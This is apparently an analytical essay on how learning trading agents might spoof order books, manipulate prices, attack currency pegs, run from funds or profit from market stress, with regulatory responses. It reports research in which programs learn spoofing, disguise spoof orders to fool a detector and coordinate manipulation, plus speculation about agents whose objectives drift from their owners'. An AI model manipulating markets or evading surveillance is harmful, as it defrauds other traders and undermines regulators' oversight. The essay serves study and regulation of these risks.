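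Evasion made the spoofing much less effective. By the third round, spoofing moved prices only 22% as much as it had originally. The spoofer's average payoff fell from 411 to 362 in the first round, 310 in the second and 303 in the third. The same trader earned 324 without any spoof orders, so from the second round on it earned less by spoofing than by trading without it. The disguised orders also traded by accident more often.

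That finding is encouraging for regulators, but the rewriting network was trained only to fool the detector and change the orders as little as possible. A spoofer trained for both profit and concealment might keep more of its profit. Wang and Wellman leave open whether a more effective disguise exists.

Their spoofer did not discover spoofing, but a learning algorithm could. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) examines a market maker's program that can place only ordinary orders and whose goal is wealth minus a penalty for holding a large inventory. The paper works out the best strategy for that goal instead of training one particular algorithm, so its result covers any learner good enough to find that strategy. For a range of penalties, the best strategy is to post a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side,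 which amounts to spoofing.

In their Nasdaq data for April 2023, orders to buy Apple shares immediately arrived 0.525 times a second when offers to buy dominated the order book, and 0.060 times a second when offers to sell did. A market maker with shares to sell can therefore profit by making offers to buy dominate, because it then finds buyers almost nine times as often. For every stock they considered, some range of penalties made spoofing the best strategy. The range was narrower when the gap between buying and selling prices was small. The more inventory risk a firm tolerated, the more often its best strategy involved spoofing. Two market makers that learned at the same time could also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

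### How noise limits what a learner can find

An optimal strategy can still be too hard to learn. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) measured how well a program learns to manipulate prices from limited data.

A single trader can exploit the simulated market because large orders move the price by less per share than small ones. In an extreme case, every order moves the price by 1 whatever its size, and trades halfway between the old price and the new one. If the price starts at 100, a trader who buys ten shares one at a time pays 100.5, then 101.5, and so on up to 109.5, for a total of 1,050. The price is now 110, so the trader can sell all ten in one order at 109.5 and receive 1,095. If the sale had moved the price by 1 for each share, it would have brought in only 1,050, and the trader would have gained nothing.

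In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as much. The trader also gets an immediately worse price on large orders, which limits how much it can buy. Each run has 21 steps, and the trader starts and ends with no shares, so it cannot profit just by holding a share that rises.

The paper compared two ways of finding the strategy. One trader was given the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its three parameters from 500 or 5,000 ordinary orders, and then computed the best strategy from its estimates. The other was a reinforcement-learning program that was given no formula and received only its inventory, the time and the price as inputs. One of its neural networks set the size of each order, and a second estimated the value of that choice. The program trained for 500 runs. The table shows average profits over 1,000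 further runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 runs | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

At the two lower levels of volatility, the learner's profit was small but statistically significant. With the same amount of data, the trader who knew the formula lost heavily because of errors in its estimates. It beat the learner only when it had ten times as much data and volatility was at its lowest level.

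At the highest volatility, no trader made a significant profit, not even one who knew the true parameters. The learner's profit averaged 11, but single runs typically differed from that by about 430, so it would take around 6,000 runs to distinguish the profit from luck. Noise therefore protects a market by making it harder for traders to learn the price impact and, once they have learned it, to tell whether they are profiting from it.

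The highest noise level, which comes from data on Microsoft shares, is probably overstated. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it for an entire large order but applied it at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the middle row, where the learner succeeded. The result at the highest level therefore may not mean that real markets are too noisy for this kind of learning.

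A more serious reservation is that the reward favoured buying from the start. At each step, it was the price times the quantity bought, minus a cost for large orders. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first and bought back at the end. In this market, either pattern makes money if the early orders are small enough, so much of what the program still had to learn was to place smaller orders, which it did during training. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can exploit a flawed market with little data, but weaker evidence that the profit motive alone led it to do so.

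It also had only one learner. *Deep Learning to Trade* finds that when many AI traders learn at once, their experiments add noise to prices, and each learns less well and earns less. A program that discovers manipulation as the only learner in a simulator may therefore not discover it when many others are learning too.

### What market statistics can reveal

A regulator usually sees prices and volumes, but not the goals of the trading programs behind them. Two papers from late 2026 try to link those goals to the market data by defining each type of trader by its reward. Both concern markets with automated market makers, which are formulas that set a price from the amounts of two assets in a pool.

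The October paper, by Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, gives three programs the same basic reward, which is the return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. Each program's reward then has an addition:

- The "rational arbitrageur" pays further penalties for volatility and for frequent trading.
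- The "manipulator" earns a bonus for every change in its position and gives little weight to the future.
- The "herd-follower" earns a bonus for holding more of the asset after its price has risen and less after it has fallen.

The programs traded on two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. The herd-follower had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy loss, and the manipulator had the fewest but longest.

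These results provide little evidence about manipulation. The manipulator traded frantically because it was rewarded for doing so, and since the programs' orders did not move prices, it could not have manipulated anything. Aldridge and colleagues also say their findings are based on one training run per set-up and on visual inspection, although elsewhere in the paper they mention averages over five runs.

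The November paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* by Aldridge (2026), models markets in which orders move prices and proves a result about what regulators can see. For example, suppose the price in each of two markets rises or falls by 1% each day, equally often. In the first, herd-followers push the price further in yesterday's direction, so the direction repeats four days out of five. In the second, arbitrageurs trade against yesterday's move, so the direction repeats one day in five. Both markets have the same volatility and the same share of bad days, but a run of falling days lasts five days on average in the first and 1.25 in the second.

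Aldridge proves this for a general version of the model with random news. Two markets with equal and opposite feedback have identical distributions of one-period returns and can have identical trading volume, so no rule based on volatility, volume, the frequency of large losses or value-at-risk (a loss that the market exceeds only with a stated small probability) can distinguish them. But when feedback is as strong as the typical piece of news, falls last 6.3 periods in the herding market and 1.2 in the other.

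Statistics that depend on the order of returns do work. One is the variance ratio, the variance of two-day returns divided by twice the variance of one-day returns, which is 1.6 and 0.4 in the two example markets. An even simpler test counts how often consecutive returns move in the same direction. If feedback is a tenth as strong as the news, about 2,700 observations are enough for this test to be right at least 95% of the time. Aldridge also proves that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

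The theorem distinguishes herding from arbitrage but not manipulators from honest traders, so a regulator who finds positive feedback still does not know who caused it or why. In the cryptocurrency data, the variance ratio was between 1.010 and 1.017, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Bad hours still clustered because volatile hours tend to follow one another, a pattern the model leaves out.

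The November paper also explains why the herd-follower's losses were brief. It could cut its holdings by half the maximum at each step and did so whenever the price fell, so it was out of the market after at most two hours of falling prices. A regulator who judged the program by its own losses would miss the longer falls it caused for others.

Automated market makers eliminate one kind of manipulation. In the pools that Aldridge models, the price depends only on what the pool contains, so a trader who buys in ten small orders and sells in one gets back exactly what it paid, minus fees. The profit of 45 in the earlier example would disappear. A trader can still profit by trading ahead of herd-followers, and simulated profit-seekers learned to do this if enough of them did it from the start. When 40% started out trading this way, nearly all the rest joined them, and the average run of price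 falls grew from 2.6 periods to 3.6. Nearly all of them stopped when only 15% started out this way.

A fee on every trade can drive out traders who follow the trend, but it gives nobody a reason to trade against them. Paying market makers to take the other side provides that reason, but the remedy is fragile. When too much money follows the trend, the market makers all leave at once, and they return only after much of that money has gone.

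### Intent in the law

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, has prohibited bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In the first criminal trial under that provision, in 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia partly on the testimony of the programmer who had built the software to Coscia's instructions. If a firm asks a program only to make a profit and the program learns to spoof, there are no such instructions to use as evidence of intent.

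The British and EU rules rely less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, and the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. The rules also cover manipulating the calculation of a benchmark. Regulators can fine a firm without proving intent, though the firm has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal cases generally require proof of a guilty state of mind.

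Spreading false information falls under a middle standard, which is whether the person knew or ought to have known it was false. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* by Byrd (2025) describes a trading program that controls a language model and can post to a social media feed that other traders read. The standard could become important for agents like this one.

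Manipulative intent can be hard to infer from a program's strategy. Cancelling a large order at the next step in nearly every case resembles a plan to cancel, but honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change. A definition based on intent to cancel also excludes some orders that mislead other traders just as much. Cartea and colleagues found that the best strategy sometimes posts a misleading order with the aim of getting it filled, because the program can then quickly reverse the position at a profit.

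An intent test also gives firms a reason not to check their logs, because a firm that sees the pattern there and leaves the program running has a much weaker claim to innocence than one that never checked.

### Liability for outcomes

Liability based on outcomes would make the firm pay whenever its program manipulates a price, regardless of intent. The best argument for it is that the gain from manipulation does not depend on intent either. The agent in the benchmark example can earn 8,000, so if regulators must prove intent and succeed in one case out of 20, the penalty must exceed 160,000 to deter the firm. If they must prove only the effect and succeed in half of cases, a penalty above 16,000 is enough. The firm can also prevent the harm by barring the program from contracts that depend on prices the program can move.

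The main argument against making firms pay for the price movements they cause is that harmless trading has the same effect on prices. A pension fund that has to buy 4,000 shares during the benchmark window raises the benchmark exactly as much as the manipulator does. If firms had to pay for every such movement, many would trade less, and market makers would probably demand a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. According to Cartea and colleagues' analysis, a wider gap makes spoofing more attractive to a learning agent.

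Effects on prices are therefore too broad a basis for liability, but a regulator can identify manipulation better if it sees a firm's contracts as well as its trades. The manipulator loses money on its purchases and profits only through its contracts. The pension fund has no such contracts. A dealer might hold the same contracts as the manipulator but also owe 10,000 shares that it must buy at the benchmark price, so it gains nothing when the benchmark rises. A rule against loss-making trades that raise the value of a firm's net position would catch the manipulator and spare the other two, without any inquiry into the program's intent. The rule would not help much against spoofing, where the profit comes from the trades themselves.

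Cartea and colleagues note that EU rules also require firms to test their trading algorithms, before any harm occurs, for unintended behaviour and for contributing to disorderly markets. The value of such a test depends on the simulator. Many firms test strategies on recorded prices, which do not react to the program's orders, so a program that has learned to move prices looks like one that merely trades at odd times. The test has to include price impact, other traders who respond to the order book, and the contracts the program will hold.

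## Attacks on currency pegs and runs on funds

Some institutions depend on a promise they can't keep if too many people sell at once. A government with a currency peg promises to hold its currency at or near a fixed rate against another currency, and an investment fund promises to buy back its investors' shares on request. Whether a trader gains by selling depends on how many others sell, and no single trader has to be large enough to break the promise. AI agents could make these promises more likely to fail if they sell more readily than people do, or more often at the same moment.

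### Sterling in September 1992

In 1992 Britain belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members kept their currencies within agreed bands against one another. A speculator who expected the pound to drop out of its band could sell it short by borrowing pounds and exchanging them for German marks. If the pound fell by 10%, a position of $10 billion would earn about $1 billion. If the peg held, the speculator would lose little more than the interest. Selling the pounds also pushed the currency down, so the trade that would profit from a fall also made the fall more likely.

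The investor George Soros held the best-known position of this kind through the Quantum Fund. *Black Wednesday*, an unsigned Financial Wiki page, puts it at roughly $10 billion, but this is only a rough guide. MoneyWeek's *16 September 1992* puts the profit at $1 billion, while the University of Portsmouth's *Why Black Wednesday still matters* puts it at £1 billion, which was then worth nearly twice as much.

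The Bank of England's defence is better documented, because *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef 2022) reconstructs it from the Bank's archives. Sterling was under only moderate pressure until the evening of Tuesday 15 September. Then news agencies reported that Helmut Schlesinger, the president of Germany's central bank, had suggested that a broader realignment of currencies would have worked better than the recent devaluation of the Italian lira. The pound fell through its ERM floor overnight. By 9:00 the next morning, the Bank had spent over £1 billion buying pounds. The government announced a rise in interest rates from 10% to 12% at 11:00 and a further rise to 15% at 2:15, but neither brought the pound back above its floor. Britain left the ERM that evening.

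The Bank had spent $22 billion of its reserves in a day. It still owned the pounds it had bought, so its net loss was just under $5 billion. If Soros made $1 billion, most of the gain from the Bank's loss went to other sellers of pounds.

It is less clear how far Soros caused the collapse. Naef uses the pressure on other European currencies to estimate that sterling would have come under much less strain without Schlesinger's remarks. Naef also blames the government's hesitation over interest rates. Naef's estimate can't settle the matter, and the explanations based on Soros and on Schlesinger's remarks overlap. Soros had met Schlesinger eight days before the collapse and came away convinced that the pound and the lira would soon fall.

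The sellers then turned to the French franc and lost. France's central bank spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, far more than Britain had, and bought all of it back over the next 23 trading days at a profit of about $215 million. Naef attributes the difference partly to France's stronger commitment to the peg and greater support from Germany. A peg's strength therefore depends on the government's reserves and its willingness to defend the peg.

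### How weak a peg has to be before it falls

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) gives the standard model of such attacks. In a simplified version, a peg has a strength s between 0 and 1 and falls if more than a share s of traders attack it. Attacking costs a trader t, and each attacker receives D > t if the peg falls.

If every trader knows s exactly, two outcomes are possible, and the theory doesn't predict which will happen. If all the traders expect an attack, they all attack and each gains D − t. If none expects one, nobody attacks, because a lone attacker would lose t.

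Morris and Shin showed that a little uncertainty removes the ambiguity. Suppose each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of s and attacks if the estimate is below some cut-off. Now take a trader whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. Everyone with a lower estimate attacks and everyone with a higher one doesn't, but this trader has no idea how its own estimate ranks among the others. It therefore considers every share of attackers from 0 to 1 equally likely, which makes the chance that the share exceeds s equal to 1 − s. At the cut-off, attacking must exactly break even:

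D × (1 − s) = t, so s = 1 − t/D

When the estimates are nearly exact, pegs weaker than this threshold fall and stronger ones survive. The threshold is 0.75 when t/D is 0.25, and 0.5 when t/D is 0.5. A peg of strength 0.7 could withstand an attack by 70% of traders, but it falls when t/D is 0.25 because attacking is cheap enough for each trader to risk being in the minority.

The outcome also depends on the amount of "hot money", meaning funds that can move quickly from one currency to another. Suppose t/D is 0.25 and a central bank will spend 40 before it gives up. If traders can sell 50, the peg's strength is 0.8 and it survives. If they can sell 60, its strength is 0.67 and it falls, even though the central bank would still spend 40. In 1992, worldwide currency trading came to $880 billion a day, about 40 times what the Bank of England spent.

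### One large trader, or many copies of one model

The traders in this model are all small. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) added one large trader and found that its presence makes the small traders more aggressive, so they attack stronger pegs. In the working-paper version, Shin, Corsetti and colleagues (2000) note that this effect can be small or even zero, depending on how well informed the large and small traders are. The effect is much stronger if the small traders can see what the large one does.

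An example shows why visibility matters. With t/D at 0.25, a peg of strength 0.8 survives an attack by small traders. Now suppose a trader with 30% of the money openly attacks it. The peg will fall if the others supply another 0.5 out of their 0.7, or about 71% of them. That is below the 75% threshold, so they join in and the peg falls. (This leaves aside anything the large trader's move reveals about the peg.)

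Many copies of one AI model could have the same effect as a large trader, even if they work for different firms. If copies that always act alike control 60% of the money, they can break any peg weaker than 0.6 without help. If the other traders see them attack and t/D is 0.5, pegs weaker than 0.8 fall. If all the traders were small and independent, the same t/D would protect every peg stronger than 0.5.

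Copies also weaken the argument for the threshold, because it assumes that traders are unsure how their estimates compare. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI systems often draw on the same data and use similar designs. When the information traders share is precise enough compared with what each knows privately, both outcomes become possible again, so a regulator who knew the peg's exact strength still couldn't tell whether it would fall.

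### Programs that learn to attack

*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) reports experiments on whether programs of the same kind act alike. Two Q-learning programs played a game in which attacking a currency peg cost 18 and doing nothing paid 0. A successful attack earned the attacker a prize, and the peg was weaker when the prize was larger. When the prize was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both programs attacked. Above 100, one attacker was enough. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

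In the first test, the prize stayed the same throughout a session, and the programs had to learn its size from their results. They almost always ended up attacking together when the prize was well above 36, and rarely did when it was below 36. At a prize of 36, an attack breaks even when the other program attacks half the time. In theory, both programs could attack or both could hold back at any prize between 18 and 100.

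Yang contrasts this with an experiment in which human participants ended up attacking together only 12% of the time. The comparison is not very informative, because the programs did so anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the prize.

In the second, more informative test, the prize varied, and each program saw only a private signal of it with some random error. The table shows the signal above which each type of player attacked, so a lower number means the player was more willing to attack. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment by Szkup and Trevino that Yang used as a model.

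| Typical error in the signal | Q-learning programs | Theory | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

People attacked more readily than the programs when signals were accurate, and less readily when signals were noisy. Yang concludes that AI speculators make crises more likely when uncertainty about the economy is high, and recommends giving traders more accurate private information.

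Both conclusions depend on the learning rate, which was 0.01 in the table. When Yang raised it to 0.1, the programs' cut-off with the noisiest signals rose from 26.8 to 63.2, making them far more cautious than people. At that rate, accurate signals lowered the cut-off to about 41, so better information would have led to more attacks. A regulator would need to know how traders' programs learn before relying on transparency.

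This is probably because a fast learner reacts strongly to a few failed attacks and switches to doing nothing, which never loses money. A similar flaw made trading programs trade too cautiously in the collusion study by Dou and colleagues.

Yang also reports that when both programs saw the same meaningless random number, they learned to attack whatever the number was. Yang describes this as being swayed by irrelevant news, but the programs were ignoring the number. The prize averaged 50, so a joint attack was worth more than 30 on average, and two programs with no useful information did well to attack every time.

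### Investors who run to protect themselves

An attacker wants the institution to fail, while an investor who withdraws money from a shaky fund would usually prefer that everyone stayed invested. The table shows payoffs for both, with numbers chosen to make the comparison easy.

| Choice | Institution holds | Institution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator attacks | −1 | 3 |
| Speculator does nothing | 0 | 0 |
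| Investor stays | 3 | −1 |
| Investor leaves | 0 | 0 |

The investor's payoffs follow Danielsson and Uthemann's model, in which an investor who runs receives the same amount whether or not a crisis follows. Running only avoids a loss, so a ban on bets against the fund would stop the speculator but would not prevent the run.

A larger stake in a fund can lead an investor to run sooner instead of protecting it, if the investor can leave but can't save the fund alone. With the payoffs above, the reasoning used for pegs implies that investors bring down a fund if withdrawals by fewer than 25% of them would be enough to make it fail. If the loss from failure rises from 1 to 3, that threshold rises to 50%.

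Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, tested AI investors in a game of this kind. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to leave early. Leaving pays 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1, so the investors who stay bear the difference. If W investors leave, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

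where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Staying is better as long as fewer than 20 of them leave. Below a θ of 0.5 it is always better to leave, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay.

In the simplest version, Q-learning investors all left when θ was below 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Like Yang's programs, they behaved as if each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave. This panic was fairly mild, since leaving was the right choice for everyone up to a θ of 0.5.

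The results were much worse when the fund could default. Its investments then returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. But the Q-learning investors kept leaving until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying was better whatever the others did.

The cause resembles the over-pruning in the collusion study, where programs permanently stopped choosing an action after bad luck. Anand and colleagues call it the "hot stove effect", after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average. With their learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row reduce a program's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of five defaults in five tries is only 1 in 3,125, but training gives such a streak thousands of chances to occur. A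 lower learning rate delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

Overreacting to bad luck can therefore protect a peg and endanger a fund, because it pushes programs toward the safe choice. That choice is to do nothing in Yang's game and to leave in the fund, so the programs attack the peg too rarely and run from the fund too often. None of these programs gained from the fund's troubles, and their owners would have earned more if the programs had stayed.

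The language-model investors made a different mistake. Each was a separate copy of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, and all received the same prompt. The risk of default hardly affected them, because they compared average payoffs correctly. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to stay, while others left because they expected a run or considered the worst case.

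This is evidence against the assumption that copies of a model will act alike. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical models reason differently. But common influences still affected their behaviour. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate signal of θ, all of them reasoned in terms of a cut-off, much as Morris and Shin's theory predicts. Removing all mention of funds and money from the prompt also reduced the number that left. A widely used prompt could therefore shift many investors in the same direction even if their individual choices varied.

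### Faster and more abrupt crises

Danielsson and Uthemann give three reasons why AI could change the course of a crisis. One is shared information, discussed above. Another is that AI systems may estimate an institution's strength more precisely than people do. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, the same institutions fail either way, but investors with rough estimates leave gradually as a fund weakens, whereas those with precise estimates all stay until the fund crosses the threshold and then all leave.

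The remaining reason is speed. Suppose AI investors always get out when they try, but people succeed only with probability p because they are slower. If a share μ of investors use AI, a crisis occurs when the system's strength is below

(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Here c is the cost of staying and b is the payoff, before that cost, if no crisis occurs. With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, a system whose investors are all human fails if its strength is below 0.3. If half the investors use AI instead, it fails below 0.4. A system of strength 0.35 therefore becomes unsafe, even though nobody's preferences or information have changed. More attempts to leave succeed, and each success drains money from the system.

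In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) predicts that crises that once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours. This prediction doesn't follow from the formula, which contains no measure of time. The model also treats AI as a rational maximiser, which describes the Q-learning investors in *Ex Machina* poorly. The prediction is still plausible, because software can place orders much faster than people, and those who leave first get the best prices. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI may calm markets after small shocks, when the best response is to stay or buy.

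### Making attacks more expensive

Given the Morris and Shin threshold, a government could protect a peg by raising the cost of attacking it or reducing the gain. Higher interest rates raise the cost because attackers have to borrow the currency. But at 15% a year, borrowing pounds for a week costs about 0.3%, compared with a gain of 10% if the pound falls by that much. Ignoring the interest earned on marks, the ratio of cost to gain, t/D, is only about 0.03. At the original rate of 10%, it would have been about 0.02, so Britain's two rate rises would have lowered the threshold only from about 0.98 to 0.97. Raising t/D to 0.5 for a one-week loan would have required an annual rate of about 260%.

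High interest rates also hurt the country that imposes them. Britain was in recession, and the government feared angering homeowners with mortgages. Traders who see this may conclude that the government will abandon the peg sooner, which weakens the peg even as high rates make attacking it more expensive.

A government can reduce the gain by adjusting an overvalued currency early, before sellers can profit much from forcing a devaluation. It can also give up the peg, as Britain did when it turned to targeting inflation. Once the currency floats, sellers can no longer unload large amounts on a central bank at a guaranteed price, and their own selling lowers the price they get. They can still bet on a fall, but they can't profit by forcing the government to abandon a peg.

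However, protecting a peg isn't always desirable. The pound was overvalued in 1992, and making attacks more expensive might have kept it overvalued for longer.

### Removing the reward for leaving first

In the fund game, investors have a reason to leave before the others because those who stay pay the cost of selling assets. Anand and colleagues show that this reason disappears if selling costs nothing. Swing pricing is meant to remove it when selling is expensive. On days when many investors leave, the fund lowers the price it pays for their shares so that they bear the selling cost.

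In their example, the fund would pay 0.8 per share instead of 1. It could raise that by selling assets worth exactly 1, the leaver's own part of the fund. Staying would then pay 2θ however many others left, and leaving would be better only if θ was below 0.4. There would no longer be a range of θ in which investors run because they expect others to run. An agent would not have to predict what other agents will do, so the language models' differing beliefs would no longer matter.

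Swing pricing would help less with the hot stove effect, which comes from bad luck and not from other investors. In the earlier example, a program would learn to avoid staying after seven defaults in a row instead of five, and the chance of seven is about 1 in 78,000. Programs might still leave a sound fund, but they would no longer impose the cost of leaving on everyone else.

The right price is hard to set because a fund has to estimate the cost of selling before it knows how far its own sales will push the market down. If 30 investors leave at once and the true cost is twice the estimate, those who stay lose again. If a fund adjusts the price only after withdrawals pass a set level, an agent that can predict the adjustment has a reason to leave just before it.

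A fund can also remove the advantage of speed by collecting withdrawal requests over a day or longer and treating them all alike. If this lowered AI investors' chance of getting out to 0.6, the same as people's, the threshold in the mixed market would fall from 0.4 back to 0.3. Withdrawal limits that take effect only in a crisis are riskier, since agents may rush to withdraw before the limits apply.

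Reducing the loss from a default works on the programs that swing pricing doesn't affect. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, while keeping the average return the same, the point at which Q-learning investors stopped leaving fell by about 0.2. These investors no longer left when staying was better regardless of what others did. A public guarantee could provide this minimum recovery, but it would shift some of the losses to the guarantor, as happens when a central bank rescues a market. Anand and colleagues also want regulators to collect data on which types of AI the investors use and how firms train them, since a safeguard that reduces runs by one type may have little effect on another.

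## AI traders that force a central bank to step in

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI trading models might learn that they earn more when markets are under stress, and might then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". Such a model would meet the payoff condition. The warning is a single sentence in the report, which gives the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole.

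AI traders that gain from unstable markets are a particular concern for a central bank, because it usually has to step in when a market fails. Traders who expect it to do so may be able to profit from the rescue as well as the crash.

### Two separate worries at the Bank of England

The committee cited no experiment to support its warning, and its account of how firms traded at the time suggested that the danger was distant. High-frequency trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks mostly ran them inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Some were experimenting with models that could trade on their own, but good training data were scarce in many markets, and managers could not easily control the risk of positions they did not understand. In the Bank's most recent survey, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous.

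Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, had made the argument at greater length a year earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined two trading programs, Val and Flo. Val estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimate. Flo predicts what other traders will do, including those who will be forced to sell.

Suppose bad news takes a bond from 100 to 97, and Flo has worked out that a heavily indebted fund must sell if the price reaches 95. Flo borrows bonds and sells them at an average of 96, which pushes the price down to 95. The fund's forced sales then push the price to 88, and Flo buys back at an average of 90, for a gain of 6 a bond. If no fund had been so close to its limit, the price would have drifted back to 97 and Flo would have lost 1 a bond, so on most days Flo has no reason to push the price down. Hall warned that this incentive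 could stay hidden in normal times and appear suddenly when a shock hit.

Hall cited the collusion study by Dou and colleagues as evidence, but none of the programs in that study profited from a crash. Dou and colleagues' later bubble simulations come closer to Flo. Hall called the speech an extended thought experiment about programs that firms might one day use, and said it did not describe anything visible in the market.

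Programs like Val pose a different risk, because if many firms use similar ones, they will hold similar positions and sell them at the same time. Hall compared this to the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly collapsed in 1998 and needed a rescue coordinated by the US Federal Reserve. Val loses money in such a crash, so its owner has a strong reason to fix it, but Flo's owner has no such reason. More variety among trading programs would reduce the risk from many programs like Val, but a varied market can still contain one like Flo.

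Since 2025 the Bank's public work has mostly concerned Val's problem. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets, and named herding as a potential risk, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The following April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) says that financial firms had not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI.

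In June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden connected the two worries in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from their original goals or from public policy. She described Project Logos, in which the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements simulate markets to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also doubted that existing rules, which were not written for autonomous agents, would remain sufficient. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

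Hall returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November 2026, which the Bank of England published as *Principals and Agents*. Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

The committee published its latest assessment two weeks later. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, alone or in groups. It links this difficulty to cyber and operational risks and does not mention agents trading to profit from stress. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey published in October,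 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee also noted that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended.

The Bank's warning about programs that seek out stress therefore still depends on Hall's argument and on academic simulations. Tests for herding are unlikely to add much evidence, because if every agent in a simulated market holds an ordinary portfolio, they all lose in a crash and none has a motive to cause one. A better test would run the same agent twice, once with an ordinary portfolio and once with contracts that pay out in a crash, and compare how it trades after a shock. Hall proposed similar stress tests in 2024, which would search a program's objectives for hidden rewards from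 amplifying shocks.

### Traders who can predict the central bank

At the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier described another way AI agents could profit from disorder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026) argues that AI traders may come to understand a central bank much better than it understands them, and may use that advantage to force it into rescues.

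Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for cases in which one side can predict how the other will respond in the situations that matter, while the other side's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. This gap is deeper than the one economists usually study, in which one side has information that the other lacks. For example, the seller of a used car knows that the brakes are worn and the buyer does not, but the buyer knows what brakes are and can hire a mechanic. Hiring an expert would not close a gap in understanding, because the first side's reasons do not translate into concepts that the other side has.

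His main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Korean champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Once the commentators worked out the logic of the move, the asymmetry was gone.

An AI system that nobody can explain does not necessarily create this problem. If it behaves erratically and understands nothing about the people it deals with, it has no such advantage over them. The lack of an explanation also matters little for something that never adapts, but a trading agent may well adapt to a regulator. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and they could rely on its effects because aspirin does not adapt to doctors.

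A central bank is unusually easy to study because its speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data. Researchers have already used language models to simulate the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. But a central bank learns about traders largely from market prices, and it can infer less from those prices if it does not know how the programs that set them respond to news.

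The evidence that AI traders have such an advantage is thin. Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas central banks change officials and face unprecedented situations. Brunnermeier accepts that people keep local and private knowledge that training data may not contain. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, copies of one language model could not agree on what the other copies would do. But a trader who wants a rescue has to predict only whether the central bank will step in, and the record on that is fairly consistent. Brunnermeier points to the 2008 crisis and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, both of which ended with interventions that favoured the markets.

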